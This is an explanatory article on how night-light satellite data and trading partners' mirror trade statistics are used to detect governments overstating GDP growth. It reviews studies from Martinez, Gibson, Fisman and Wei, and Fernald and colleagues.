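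The timing is also consistent with overstatement. The gradient was larger in years of low growth, which Martinez identified from the lights, data that governments could not have altered. Among poor countries, it appeared only after they became too rich to qualify for the World Bank's cheapest aid. beSpacific's *Visualizing Economic Growth in Dictatorships*, a summary of the published study, notes that a country's figures became more suspicious as it moved towards dictatorship and less so as it moved away. Changes within a country are useful evidence because its climate and geography stay the same, but a change of regime can bring new economic policies as well as new statisticians.

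In the 2018 draft, Martinez also found a larger gradient in the year before an election. He found no gradient among countries that subscribed to the International Monetary Fund's Special Data Dissemination Standard, which sets rules for the quality and availability of statistics from countries that want to borrow on international markets. Both results deserve less weight than the published findings because the draft covered a shorter period and fewer countries.

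The draft also has results on which institutions restrain governments. The gradient was larger in countries that lacked an elected legislature, an elected executive, a constitutional court, or a central bank in control of monetary policy. It was also larger in civilian dictatorships than in military or royal ones, and in countries with a history of communist rule. Published measures of corruption and transparency did not account for it, and later revisions of the GDP data did not remove it. Waiting a few years for better figures, or trusting only governments with a good transparency rating, would therefore not avoid the bias.

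There seem to be limits to how far a government can misrepresent its economy. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2022), where he then taught, Martinez argued that a catastrophe is hard to hide, and gave Venezuela as an example. Its government could blame foreigners for the crisis, but people there could see for themselves that things were going badly.

### One average for many governments

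The 35% figure is relative to democracies, so it leaves out any exaggeration common to both kinds of government. If democracies overstated their growth by 10%, autocracies would be overstating theirs by nearly 50%.

The 1.35 factor is also an average, and the regression doesn't estimate dishonesty separately for each country. Two governments with the same Freedom House score receive the same factor, even if one has an honest statistical office and the other invents its figures. A country's reported growth may be high relative to its night lights because its government is lying or because a new oil field has opened. Dividing a particular dictatorship's reported growth rate by 1.35 would therefore give a false impression of accuracy.

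The average is more useful for comparing groups of countries. Five of the world's 20 fastest-growing economies between 1992 and 2013 were democracies by official figures, compared with ten after Martinez's adjustment. In the 2018 draft, which covers a shorter period, the countries that entered the top 20 after adjustment included Cape Verde, Estonia, Latvia, South Korea and the Dominican Republic. Those that left included Bhutan, Laos, the United Arab Emirates, Sudan and Ethiopia. China and Myanmar stayed near the top, but by the adjusted figures their economies grew to less than two and a half times their original size, rather than more than three times.

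These changes affect any research that compares economic systems using official growth figures. For example, Alvarez, Geloso and Scheck (2024) adjusted for false statistics from autocracies in *Revisiting the relationship between economic freedom and development*. The adjustment is reasonable when a study covers dozens of autocracies, because individual errors in both directions can partly cancel out, but it is much less reasonable when a conclusion depends on China alone.

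### An earlier estimate in percentage points

Before Martinez, Magee and Doces (2015) compared regimes in this way in *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*. Some economists had concluded that dictatorships grow faster than democracies, and Magee and Doces suspected that false data had produced this result. They compared the growth rates that governments reported to the World Bank with growth estimated from night lights, and found that dictatorships overstated annual growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

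They estimate overstatement as a constant gap. If a dictatorship and a democracy have the same growth in light, and the dictatorship typically reports one percentage point more GDP growth, that point is the estimated overstatement. Martinez objected that the gap could have other causes. For example, an autocracy that connected fewer homes to the grid as it grew richer would report more growth than expected from its lights, even if its figures were accurate. He includes a term for such differences in his own regression and looks for exaggeration in the elasticity instead.

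The two estimates are nevertheless similar in size. An exaggeration of 35% adds 0.7 percentage points to true growth of 2% and 1.4 points to true growth of 4%, and both lie within Magee and Doces's range. This agreement would be more reassuring if the studies had used different evidence. Both rely on night lights and on the World Bank's collection of official GDP figures, so if lights understate growth in autocracies for some reason neither study considered, both estimates are too high.

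### Do democracies misreport too?

Because Martinez's method uses democracies as the baseline, it cannot show how honestly they report growth. In *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019) examined whether elected governments exaggerate growth and whether doing so wins them votes. They used data on 132 countries from 1992 to 2008 and allowed the relationship between light and GDP to differ by country. They treated reported growth as suspicious only when the part that light did not explain varied with political conditions.

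Chan and colleagues measured popularity using a rating from 0 to 1 in a commercial guide to political risk, which draws on opinion polls and was available from 2001. In democracies, a move from the lowest rating to the highest was associated with three percentage points more reported growth than predicted from night lights. They found no clear link in autocracies. To check whether the smaller autocratic sample explained this, they drew 1,000 random samples of the same size from the democracies, and the link was positive in all but two of them.

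They then found that unexplained growth in one year went with higher popularity in the next, but high popularity did not predict unexplained growth a year later. They also used the World Values Survey, which asks people how they would vote if there were an election tomorrow. One extra point of unexplained growth went with an increase of about half a point in the share who intended to vote for the governing party.

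Chan and colleagues concluded that exaggerating growth makes governments more popular. But their "unexplained growth" is all the growth that night lights don't capture, which includes a great deal of real growth. If software firms or farms have a good year, GDP will grow faster than the light seen at night, people will be better off, and the government will become more popular. That would produce the same result, in the same order, without any false statistics. The estimate for voting intentions also comes from only 89 observations.

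Another of their results is harder to explain in this way. Within democracies, reported growth exceeded the light-based prediction by less when corruption was low and the bureaucracy was competent, as one would expect if these institutions restrain manipulation. This doesn't prove that they do, because corrupt countries may also have other features that raise GDP relative to light. Elections made no clear difference on average, though there was weak evidence that unpopular governments reported more unexplained growth in election years.

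The lack of a link in autocracies does not show that their governments report growth honestly. If a dictatorship inflated its growth by 35% every year, its reported GDP would always rise steeply with its night lights. Chan and colleagues' method would treat that steepness as a feature of the country and remove it before looking for manipulation. Their method is safer than Martinez's when economies differ for reasons other than manipulation, but it can detect almost nothing when a government exaggerates consistently.

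### Exaggeration by Chinese cities

Comparing local governments within one country avoids some of these problems because they share a political system and accounting rules. In China, where officials' careers depend partly on growth, local governments calculated their own GDP until 2020. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared 292 cities' official GDP from 2011 to 2019 with GDP inferred from night lights over the same period.

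On average, the cities overstated their growth by 2.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found the same average when they replaced the lights with a benchmark derived from the central government's national GDP. That benchmark doesn't use satellite data, so the gap is unlikely to come from something unusual about Chinese lighting. The second comparison shows that the cities' figures were too high relative to the national figure, but not whether the national figure was right. Martinez thought this kind of exaggeration by local governments was peculiar to China, so the cities may be a poor guide to how other autocracies produce false figures.

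Wang and colleagues mainly studied whether publicity makes officials more honest. From 2011 the central government required cities to open official accounts on social media, and the cities joined the messaging platform WeChat at different times. The researchers measured how active citizens were in public affairs by counting lawsuits against the authorities and comments on government message boards, relative to population.

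After a city joined WeChat, its overstatement of growth fell by about half a percentage point on average, but the change depended heavily on how civically engaged its citizens were. The estimates imply a fall of 1.3 points in a city whose civic engagement was one standard deviation above average, and a rise of about a third of a point in a city one standard deviation below. Posts with specific economic data were associated with less exaggeration, and promotional posts without data were associated with more. Wang and colleagues argue that active citizens can check specific claims, while officials in less engaged cities gain another place to promote their record.

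Cities that joined WeChat early might have been more honest to begin with. To test this, Wang and colleagues looked at sulphur dioxide emissions, which satellites can also detect. Local governments had reasons to understate these too, but did not have to publish the figures on social media. Joining WeChat made no clear difference to the gap between official emissions and satellite readings, so a general difference in honesty is a less likely explanation for the GDP results.

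The size of the effect is uncertain. Wang and colleagues also used a statistical technique meant to separate WeChat's effect from other differences between cities, and found a fall of about three points. This is hard to believe because it exceeds the entire average overstatement. The direction of the result does fit Martinez's view that outside scrutiny limits exaggeration. Wang and colleagues add that publishing a figure does little if nobody is able or willing to challenge it.

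### Growth under personalist rule

If exaggeration varies between types of autocracy, it could also distort comparisons among them. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu distinguish personalist regimes, where one ruler or a small group holds power (such as Mobutu's Zaire), from institutionalised ones, where a party, an army or a legislature restrains the leader (such as China after Mao). Between 1961 and 2010, reported growth averaged 2.40% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones.

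Blattman and colleagues then compared countries before and after regime changes, allowing for the slumps during which such changes often happen. They tried seven combinations of measures of autocracy and personal power. In three, personalist regimes did significantly worse than both democracies and institutionalised autocracies, with GDP about 1% lower in the first year after a move from democracy to personalist rule. In the other four, they found no significant difference. Institutionalised autocracies did not do significantly worse than democracies in any of the seven.

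Personalist regimes might have shown poor results because they understated their GDP. Blattman and colleagues checked this with an analysis modelled on Martinez's and found no consistent evidence of it. Their GDP data end in 2010, before the VIIRS satellite record begins, so they relied on the same older generation of satellites as Martinez. The check also does not rule out that both kinds of autocracy overstated their growth.

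That would affect the comparison with democracies. If institutionalised autocracies had exaggerated their growth by Martinez's average of 35%, their true growth would have been 1.7% a year instead of 2.3%, well below the rate democracies reported. Personalist regimes would have grown by only 1.0%. Martinez estimated the 35% for autocracies in general and for a later period, so these figures are only illustrative. But in his 2018 draft he found the largest gradients in civilian and communist dictatorships, a group that includes institutionalised party states such as China. So the autocracies that appear to match democracies may be among those with the least reliable growth figures.

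## When do night lights mislead?

Most estimates based on night lights, including Martinez's, assume that a given change in light means about the same change in GDP in one place as in another. That is hard to test below the national level because few countries publish GDP for small areas. China, Indonesia and the United States do, and Gibson and colleagues compared 16 to 20 years of these figures with satellite data for 2,342 counties and urban districts in China, 497 districts in Indonesia and 3,109 US counties. They found that lights were much better at showing which local economies were large than which were growing.

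### Strong between places, weak over time

Three earlier studies of Chinese and US counties and states found an elasticity of GDP with respect to light close to 1 when comparing places with one another, so a county with twice as much light had about twice the GDP. Over time within each place, the elasticity was usually below 0.1, so 10% more light went with less than 1% more GDP. *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer* (Gibson 2020) reports that lights account for 70% of the differences in GDP between US states but less than 4% of the variation in their yearly growth.

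Los Angeles is brighter than a farming county because people have been building there for well over a century. The stock of buildings changes very little from one year to the next, so sensor faults, weather and new types of lamp cause much of the yearly change in recorded light. This noise pulls the estimated elasticity of GDP with respect to light towards zero.

The best-known evidence for night lights looks weaker than it first did. Henderson and colleagues ran a regression on yearly data for 188 countries that appeared to explain 77% of the variation in GDP within countries. But that figure included variation explained by year effects as well as by lights. Most economies grew between 1992 and 2008, so the year alone predicts much of the rise in GDP. When Gibson and colleagues reran the regression on the same data and left the year effects out of the count, the figure fell to 21%. The estimated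 elasticity is still 0.28 because the equation is the same, but any single country may lie much further from the fitted line than the 77% implied.

The elasticity also depends on the size of the areas compared. These are the results for changes over time between 2012 and 2019, using one version of the VIIRS data:

| Country | Elasticity, counties or districts | Variation explained | Elasticity, provinces or states | Variation explained |
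|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.18 | 7% | 0.66 | 29% |
| Indonesia | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 12% |
| United States | 0.18 | 5% | 0.07 | 2% |

Combining counties into provinces more than triples the elasticity of GDP to night lights in China, while combining them into states cuts it by more than half in the US. In China, GDP rises more with light in cities than in the countryside, and simulations by Gibson and colleagues suggest that adding the two together inflates the elasticity. The US has no such gap, and combining counties lowers the elasticity there. Noise in the satellite data explains little of the Chinese result, since correcting for it only reduced the ratio of the provincial elasticity to the county one from 3.6 to 3.2.

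Economists often apply an elasticity from national data to a district or a village, which can mislead if the local elasticity is different. In 2020, for example, Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimated that India's sudden withdrawal of banknotes in 2016 had reduced light by 12 percentage points. They multiplied this by the national elasticity of 0.3 and put the loss of output at 3.6%. With an elasticity of 0.1, roughly what Gibson and colleagues found in their most local data for China and Indonesia, the loss would be 1.2%.

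### New lights and brighter lights

A county's total light can rise because lamps appear on land that used to be dark or because places that already had lamps become brighter. Gibson and colleagues separated the two for US counties between 2012 and 2019:

log GDP = 0.27 × log lit area + 0.03 × log average brightness + county effect + year effect

The standard errors are 0.04 for lit area and 0.03 for brightness, so there is no clear sign that brightness matters. Earlier research in India and Indonesia found a similar result with the older satellites. In India, poverty varied with changes in lit area but not with changes in brightness.

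Total light, the usual measure, does not separate an increase in lit area from an increase in brightness. A county's total can rise by 10% because of a new suburb or because its existing streets get stronger lamps, but only the new suburb is likely to reflect faster economic growth.

Light also falls less readily than output, because towns rarely turn off their streetlights in a recession. A fall in light therefore suggests a larger change in GDP than a rise of the same size does. Gibson and colleagues estimate that a 1% rise in light goes with a 0.14% rise in GDP, and a 1% fall with a 0.22% fall. Henderson and colleagues had found no such asymmetry in their national data.

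### What the satellites miss

The limits of what a satellite can detect from over 800 kilometres up help explain why lit area matters. VIIRS passes over well after midnight, and the DMSP readings that continue the old series after 2013 date from around 3 a.m. In one experiment, researchers took lamps into dark wilderness to test what the DMSP sensors could detect. They needed a bank of 1,000-watt sodium lamps, the kind that light large warehouses, with shields to direct the light upwards, and the satellites still detected the light on only half the nights.

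Gibson and colleagues illustrate the consequences with the example of Iowa farmers who earn more because grain prices have risen. If the farmers eat out more often, the local diner may stay open until nine and hang fluorescent tubes over some outdoor tables, but the satellite data won't show the extra light. If they buy winter homes in Arizona, the data will show floodlit building sites and later the streetlights of a new suburb.

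Much of a modern economy resembles the diner. An accountancy firm, a hospital or a data centre can produce far more without adding an outdoor lamp. Farming is a particular problem in poor countries, because a good harvest lights up nothing. The elasticity of farm output with respect to light is about a tenth of that for urban activity. (Vietnam's dragon fruit growers are an exception, since they light their fields at night to make the plants flower.)

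Changes in lamp colour can also distort the readings. VIIRS is most sensitive to wavelengths from about 500 to 900 nanometres, which excludes most blue light and includes near-infrared light that people cannot see. White LEDs emit a large share of their light as blue, while the orange sodium lamps they often replace shine almost entirely within the sensor's range. A town that switches from sodium lamps to LEDs may therefore look much dimmer to the satellite even if its residents see no change in brightness.

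The older DMSP satellites have different faults. Saturation affects few squares in most countries, but it hides differences in brightness within big cities. In the 2013 image of London, Gibson found that 77% of squares had the maximum brightness value. Heathrow looked no brighter than the suburbs around it, although VIIRS recorded it as three times as bright as the brightest part of Oxford.

DMSP images are also blurred. Towards the edge of its sweep, the sensor views the ground at an angle and collects light from a wider area, but the system assigns all of it to a small square in the middle. The onboard computer also merges squares to save memory, and the recorded positions are off by about three kilometres on average. As a result, three small towns near Oxford appear to have five or six times their actual lit area. This is a serious fault if lit area is the part of the signal that follows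 growth, because a field that already appears lit due to a nearby town cannot become newly lit when someone builds on it.

VIIRS avoids most of this blurring and saturation, and its readings predicted the GDP of almost 300 European regions 80% better than DMSP readings did. But it still observes late at night and picks up little activity from farming or daytime services. It also cannot detect blue light, which is a growing problem as LEDs spread.

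### Growing economies that get darker

In the United States, total light has been falling while real GDP has grown by about 2% a year. Gibson and colleagues find this decline in all three satellite products they used, in cities and elsewhere. The positive elasticities for US counties are consistent with the national decline because the year effects absorb it. The elasticities show only that counties whose light held up better also tended to grow faster, not how fast the country as a whole grew.

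The decline extends beyond the US. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Satellite imagery reveals increasing volatility in human night-time activity*, analysed 1.16 million daily VIIRS images from 2014 to 2022. Over that period, brightening added light equal to 34% of the 2014 world total and dimming removed 18%, for a net increase of 16%. Where light changed, it changed 6.6 times on average, and yearly averages hide most of those changes.

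Light fell by 33% in France, 22% in the United Kingdom and 21% in the Netherlands. Li and colleagues attribute this to LEDs, energy-saving rules and measures against light pollution. Europe's dimming closely follows national borders, which fits that explanation because lighting rules change more abruptly at a border than economic conditions do.

Venezuela's light fell by more than 26% because its economy and power grid were collapsing. With an elasticity of 0.3, that fall would imply GDP about 9% lower than in a country whose lights had not changed. France's decline in light would imply GDP about 11% lower, but its economy grew over those years. Year effects would not correct this error, because they remove only changes common to all countries, and countries have replaced their lamps at different times.

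Light can also rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with current output. Oil wells often burn off unwanted gas, and reductions in this flaring accounted for 46% of the area that dimmed abruptly. A rule that makes an oil company sell the gas instead would darken the site and could raise GDP. Northern India brightened mainly in the early years of the period, when national programmes were connecting villages to the grid and installing streetlights. Li and colleagues warn that simple correlations between light and GDP may mislead, and France and Venezuela are strong examples.

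### Different relationships in different countries

Even without LEDs, the same amount of growth may produce far more light in one country than in another. Roger (2018), in *Blinded by the Light*, compares Poland and Thailand, which have fairly reliable statistics and grew by similar amounts between 1992 and 2013. Poland's light increased 2.5-fold and Thailand's almost fivefold. Applying an elasticity of 0.3 to both would make Thailand's economy appear to have grown by over 20% more than Poland's, or about one percentage point more a year. That gap is about as large as the exaggeration Magee and Doces found in dictatorships. An ordinary difference between two countries with honest statistics could therefore be mistaken for fraud. Such differences matter less in an average over many countries if they are unrelated to the type of regime.

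Using a separately estimated elasticity for each country would hide steady exaggeration, as it does in Chan and colleagues' method. Roger instead estimates each country's elasticity, then replaces it with the value predicted from the country's characteristics. He chooses which characteristics to use by repeatedly leaving one country out and checking how well the others predict its elasticity.

Using a single elasticity for all countries produced corrections to official growth that were as large for countries with the best statistics as for those with the worst, which suggests that many of the corrections were wrong. Roger's method made smaller corrections where the data were good. It still found a gap in five African countries that had recently overhauled their GDP statistics: Botswana, Ethiopia, Ghana, Niger and Nigeria. They reported average growth of 7.5% a year between 2003 and 2013,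 while the estimate from night lights was 5.4%. One explanation is that better surveys found businesses that had existed for years, and the new figures counted their output as recent growth.

Roger calls these results suggestive. If governments that exaggerate tend to share some characteristic, such as an oil-dominated economy, the method's second step may count part of the exaggeration as a normal effect of that characteristic.

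### Better data for poor countries

Some of the faults in the old images can be repaired. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Illuminating the Global South*, built a continuous series for 1992 to 2023. To reduce blurring, they studied lit squares next to dark ones, where much of the light is likely to be spillover from brighter neighbours. They estimated how this spillover fades with distance and subtracted it across the images. They replaced saturated values with estimates based on special images taken at lower sensitivity. They also trained a program on data from 2013, when both systems were running, to convert VIIRS readings into what the old satellites would have recorded.

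In data from 173 countries, the elasticity of GDP with respect to light was about 0.85 between countries, 0.27 for changes within countries from 1992 to 2019, and 0.15 to 0.17 for changes within countries over shorter intervals. Correcting the light data made little difference to these national results, presumably because light that spills into the next square usually stays in the same country.

Correcting the data mattered more at local level. Chiovelli and colleagues divided Africa into squares about 28 kilometres wide and compared their lights with household surveys from 34 countries. When a square changed from dark to lit, the average schooling of people aged 15 to 39 rose by about an eighth of a year relative to other squares, and household wealth and access to electricity also rose slightly. With the uncorrected data, most of these relationships were too weak to distinguish from zero.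 The relationship over time was also weaker in rural areas than in towns.

### Tests in Japan and India

Two publications from 2026 report much stronger relationships, though neither tests whether lights can expose false growth figures. Otomo (2026), *Correlation Between Nighttime Light and Various Statistical Indicators in Japan*, an extended translation of a 2021 paper, compares Japanese municipalities using DMSP data for 2010. Light accounted for 88% of the variation in shops per unit of area, but only 14% of the variation in average household income and 2% in doctors per head. Shop density and average light both measure how built-up a place is, so their close match is unsurprising. The low figure for income suggests that in a rich country with few dark towns, light is a poor guide to how well off people are. The comparison covers a single year, so it provides no evidence on growth.

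The Indian test does concern growth. India publishes output for its states only once a year, 12 to 18 months late. In October 2026 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, published a study by members of its staff that estimated quarterly growth in three states from past growth, VIIRS lights and Google searches. The correlation between light growth and output growth was 0.90 in Maharashtra, 0.79 in Karnataka and 0.66 in Gujarat, according to Business Standard's *Satellite lights, Google Trends can help estimate state growth* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *How the RBI uses toll and satellite data to track activity* (2026) gives the typical error of each version of the model, in percentage points:

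| Version of the model | Gujarat | Karnataka | Maharashtra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth only | 5.10 | 2.88 | 2.71 |
| With lights | 2.20 | 1.79 | 1.75 |
| With lights and searches | 1.94 | 1.32 | 1.67 |

Lights account for most of the improvement, which seems at odds with Beyer and colleagues' finding that quarterly light growth is almost all noise. One reason may be that the correlations follow one state at a time, so they include national booms and slumps, which year or quarter effects would remove in a comparison of many places. The pandemic was the largest of these, although the relationship stayed strong when the researchers left out the quarters it affected. They had also picked favourable cases, as Ghosh, Singh and Kuruganti (2025) explained in an earlier presentation, *Bridging Data Gaps*, selecting the three states for their industry and data quality. At that stage, the model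 predicted the direction of growth correctly 82% of the time in Maharashtra and Gujarat but only 63% in Karnataka, where guessing would get about half right.

The RBI model is useful for estimating official growth before it is published, but it can't independently check that growth because the researchers fitted the model to official figures. If a state had always overstated its growth, the model's estimates would be too high as well. India publishes state output only annually, so the quarterly figures used to fit the model were themselves estimates.

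### Where lights are worth using

Lights work best over long periods in countries that are still extending their towns and power grids. Chiovelli and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of GDP with respect to VIIRS light between 2014 and 2019 was 0.40 in Africa and 0.15 worldwide. Poor countries also often have the weakest statistics, so even a rough second estimate is valuable there. Such an estimate is more reliable for a group of countries, or for a gap as large as Myanmar's, than for a difference of a point or two in one country.

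Large shocks also show up in night lights, sometimes within days. Li and colleagues found sudden dimming across Asia during the lockdowns of early 2020, including in industrial districts of China and India. But in 2022 the lights of northern France and Belgium also dimmed sharply, partly because authorities switched off streetlights to save energy. Daily images can show precisely when a shock happened, but measuring the lost output requires other evidence.

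Lights are least useful for checking one year's growth in a rich country. Gibson and colleagues estimate that in US states, 10% more light goes with 0.7% more GDP, with a margin of error from a 0.4% fall to a 1.7% rise. That range is about as wide as a normal year's growth in the US, and it covers only the uncertainty in the average relationship between light and GDP. Lights also explain only 2% of the variation in the states' GDP over time.

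## What do trading partners' records reveal?

Trade records are better suited than night lights to checking growth over short periods because customs services usually publish them monthly, broken down by value and product. Mirror trade statistics are the partner country's figures for the same trade flow. For China's imports from Korea, for example, they are Korea's figures for its exports to China. Comparing the two countries' figures can expose false declarations. The partners' figures can also show how much a country is buying from abroad, which is a rough guide to how its economy is doing.

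### Why honest records disagree

Exporters usually report the value of goods at the port of departure, while importers add freight and insurance, so the import figure should be somewhat higher even if nobody has made a mistake. The figures also differ because goods at sea on 31 December count as exports in one year and imports in the next. Russia's central bank puts the average delay in world trade at three to four weeks. This hardly affects annual totals when trade is steady, because goods arriving late from the previous December roughly offset those still at sea at the end of the current one. But if trade suddenly collapses, the delay can create a large gap between export and import figures for a month or two.

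Goods that pass through a third country cause more mismatches between partners' records. Under international guidelines, customs services should record imports by country of origin and exports by last known destination. Suppose a Chinese factory sells phones to an American wholesaler, who later sells some of them to a shop in Canada. China records an export to the United States, and Canada records an import from China. Both have followed the guidelines, but Canada's recorded imports from China exceed China's recorded exports to Canada.

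American and Mexican figures for US semiconductor exports to Mexico differed by about $10.2 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026). The American figure included chips made elsewhere, which Mexico attributed to the countries where they were made. Only about 30% of countries report the value and destination of their re-exports (goods they import and sell on without significant processing), and about 20% also report where the goods came from.

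### One flow, step by step

A joint working group reconciled Canadian and Chinese figures for 2016 in Statistics Canada's *Comparing Canada's and China's bilateral trade data* (2018). The UN Statistics Division's *IMTS Bilateral asymmetries* (2019) uses the results as a worked example. For goods going from China to Canada, the steps are as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Step | Canada's imports | China's exports | Gap |
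|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 48.6 | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Remove Chinese goods that reached Canada through other countries | 27.9 | 27.3 | 0.6 |
| Remove goods affected by shipping delays | 27.7 | 27.3 | 0.4 |
| Remove foreign goods that China re-exported | 27.7 | 27.2 | 0.5 |

Canada recorded $21.3 billion more in imports from China than China recorded in exports to Canada. Nearly all of the gap came from goods shipped through third countries, about four-fifths through the United States. Freight and insurance did not add to the gap because Canada, unusually, leaves them out of its import values.

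China's import figures include goods that arrive through other countries, which can make its imports look larger than its partner's exports. Canada reported exports to China of $15.8 billion, while China reported imports from Canada of $18.3 billion, or $2.5 billion more. Removing $0.6 billion of Canadian re-exports lowers the Canadian figure to $15.2 billion. Removing $3.5 billion of goods that arrived through other countries and $1.2 billion of freight and insurance lowers the Chinese figure to $13.6 billion, which is $1.6 billion less than Canada's. The published gap is therefore not evidence that Canadian exporters hid sales, because the adjustments reverse it.

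The remaining gap of $0.5 billion in Chinese exports to Canada is less than 2% of the flow, but it hides larger gaps for particular products. For mobile phones, Canada still recorded $687 million more than China after the adjustment for third countries. For video game consoles, it recorded $590 million less, and the adjustment had widened that gap. China also reported importing $213 million of Canadian durum wheat in a year when Canada reported exporting none. Pudasaini's *Bilateral Trade Asymmetries between Nepal and India* describes a similar pattern, in which the totals broadly agree but the gaps for some products are too large for freight and insurance to explain.

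Such remainders justify an investigation, but they don't show that anyone lied. The UN Statistics Division recommends going back to the original customs declarations and, if necessary, contacting the companies. The OECD publishes a dataset that reconciles the two sides of each flow. It is useful for measuring trade but less useful for finding fraud, because it replaces two conflicting figures with one compromise figure.

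### The missing imports from Hong Kong

Fraud is easier to identify from the pattern of the gaps than from their size. Importers gain more by evading tax on highly taxed goods, so evasion should make the gap grow with the tax rate, whereas shipping delays and rerouting should not. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, tested this on goods that Hong Kong sold to mainland China in 1998. For each of 1,663 narrowly defined products, they calculated

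gap = log(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − log(imports recorded by China)

They then compared the gap with the tax rate, meaning the Chinese tariff plus value-added tax. The fitted line was

gap = constant + 2.93 × tax rate

Each extra percentage point of tax widened the gap between Hong Kong's recorded exports and China's recorded imports by about 3%. If Hong Kong exported equal amounts of two products, one taxed at 30% and the other at 40%, China would typically record about 25% less of the second.

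For the average product, the gap was negative, meaning China recorded more goods from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded sending. Hong Kong was passing on over five times as much from other countries as it exported of its own goods, and Chinese customs officers evidently counted some of this as Hong Kong's own exports. That would make a simple comparison of totals unreliable. But the tax was the same whichever origin the officers recorded, so their mistakes should have shifted the gap for all products without making it grow with the tax rate.

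Furniture provides a more direct test. In 1996 Chinese tax rates within narrow groups of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed items than for the least taxed. In 1997 China made furniture taxes uniform, and that difference shrank to about 3%. Fisman and Wei also found that the tax rate had no effect on the gap for products that were entirely exempt from tariffs.

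Importers seem to have cheated mainly by declaring goods as similar products with lower taxes. For a given tax rate, the gap between the two sides' records was larger when similar products had lower taxes. There was also limited evidence that importers understated prices. There was little evidence that they hid whole shipments, since the total quantities recorded by the two sides did not diverge as taxes rose.

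If the true amount of trade stays the same, this much evasion makes revenue proportional to t × e^(−2.93t), where t is the tax rate. Revenue then peaks at a rate of 1 ÷ 2.93, or 34%. The average rate was 36%, and Fisman and Wei concluded that a further increase would reduce revenue.

Here private importers were deceiving their own government, rather than a government deceiving outsiders, but unrecorded imports can still distort GDP. When statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending, they subtract imports, because the country did not produce them. If the figures for household spending include a smuggled car but the import figures do not, GDP is too high by the value of the car. Growth is distorted only if the share of imports that goes unrecorded changes.

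### Partners' exports as a measure of Chinese demand

When Chinese factories need more components or households buy more foreign goods, other countries' exports to China rise. Chinese officials have no control over how Germany or Japan records those exports. In *Is China Fudging its Figures?* (2015), Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel, then economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, tested Chinese statistics against exports from the United States, the euro area and Japan, which supplied 35–40% of the world's exports to China.

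Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel added up exports from all partners in the later version, *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (2019), which appeared in a journal in 2021. They included exports to Hong Kong, because many of these goods continue to the mainland, but left out trade between Hong Kong and the mainland to avoid counting goods twice. They adjusted for price changes using American export prices, weighted by what China and Hong Kong import, and compared each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier to account for seasonal swings.

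To check that imports are a reasonable guide to activity, they calculated the correlation between import growth and GDP growth in 165 countries from 1990 to 2014. It was nearly 0.8 in countries whose statistics the Penn World Table grades A, but only 0.36 in those graded D. In China, which was graded D, it was about 0.6. Bad GDP figures are the most likely reason for the weaker correlation in D countries, since allowing for income and the size of the economy made only a modest difference.

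Fernald and colleagues then asked which Chinese statistics followed the partners' records most closely. Their 14 candidates were GDP, electricity output, industrial production, exports, consumer expectations, new floor space, rail freight, road freight, air passengers, government revenue, residential property investment, fixed asset investment, bank lending and retail sales.

They combined these using principal components. The first principal component of a set of series is a weighted average, with weights that capture as much of the series' shared movement as possible. If electricity, freight and retail sales all slow down together, it falls sharply. If only one of them slows, it moves much less. Fernald and colleagues calculated this index for every possible combination of the 14 series, from single indicators to the full set, which makes 2¹⁴ − 1, or 16,383. For each one, they estimated

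import growth = constant + β × index + γ × change in exchange rate + error

The exchange rate is there because a weaker currency makes foreign goods dearer, which can reduce imports even when the economy is doing well. The best combination had eight indicators: consumer expectations, electricity, exports, fixed asset investment, new floor space, industrial production, rail freight and retail sales. Fernald and colleagues named it the China Cyclical Activity Tracker. The table gives the typical error in predicting import growth, measured in standard deviations of import growth, so lower is better:

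| Measure | 2000–2015 | 2016–2018 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP alone | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Electricity alone | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| All 14 indicators | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Eight-indicator index | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Fernald and colleagues estimated the index on the earlier years, but they chose it from thousands of combinations partly because it did well in 2016–2018. Its low error for those later years is therefore weaker evidence than a true forecast would be. The full set of 14 indicators is a fairer comparison because nobody picked it for its fit, and it also did much better than GDP alone. The other 13 indicators did slightly better without GDP than with it.

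### Did Chinese GDP become more accurate?

In the 2015 version, GDP and the exchange rate together explained 13% of the variation in import growth from 2000 to 2007, but 69% from 2008 to 2014. Fernald and colleagues concluded that official GDP had become much more informative. They suggested that Chinese leaders were dissatisfied with the old figures and needed better ones to manage the financial crisis.

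The crisis may account for part of the improvement. In 2008 and 2009, imports and GDP both fell steeply and then recovered. A large shared swing raises the percentage explained even if the statistics are no more accurate. Fernald and colleagues acknowledged this in the 2019 version, but found that their combined indices still followed imports better after the crisis than before it. GDP's improvement did not last. From about 2013, reported growth declined smoothly and gently, while import growth and the eight-indicator index varied about as much as they had before the crisis.

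Fernald and colleagues judged this calm largely spurious. In 2015, for example, imports and the index both pointed to a marked slowdown. Reported GDP growth still tended to move in the right direction, but by too little. Officials would produce this pattern if they reported too much growth in bad years and too little in good ones, and the average over several years could still be close to the truth. The test can't show whether the smoothing was deliberate, because an office with poor coverage of small firms might also miss some of the ups and downs.

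The published index sometimes agrees with official GDP. In mid-2019, both showed growth slightly below trend. The San Francisco Fed's *China Cyclical Activity Tracker*, updated in June 2026, shows growth in the year to the end of 2025 about half a standard deviation below trend.

### Why the test cannot measure average growth

Fernald and colleagues removed the long-run trend from each of these series before comparing them. Their results therefore concern the rises and falls around the trend (the business cycle), not the level of growth.

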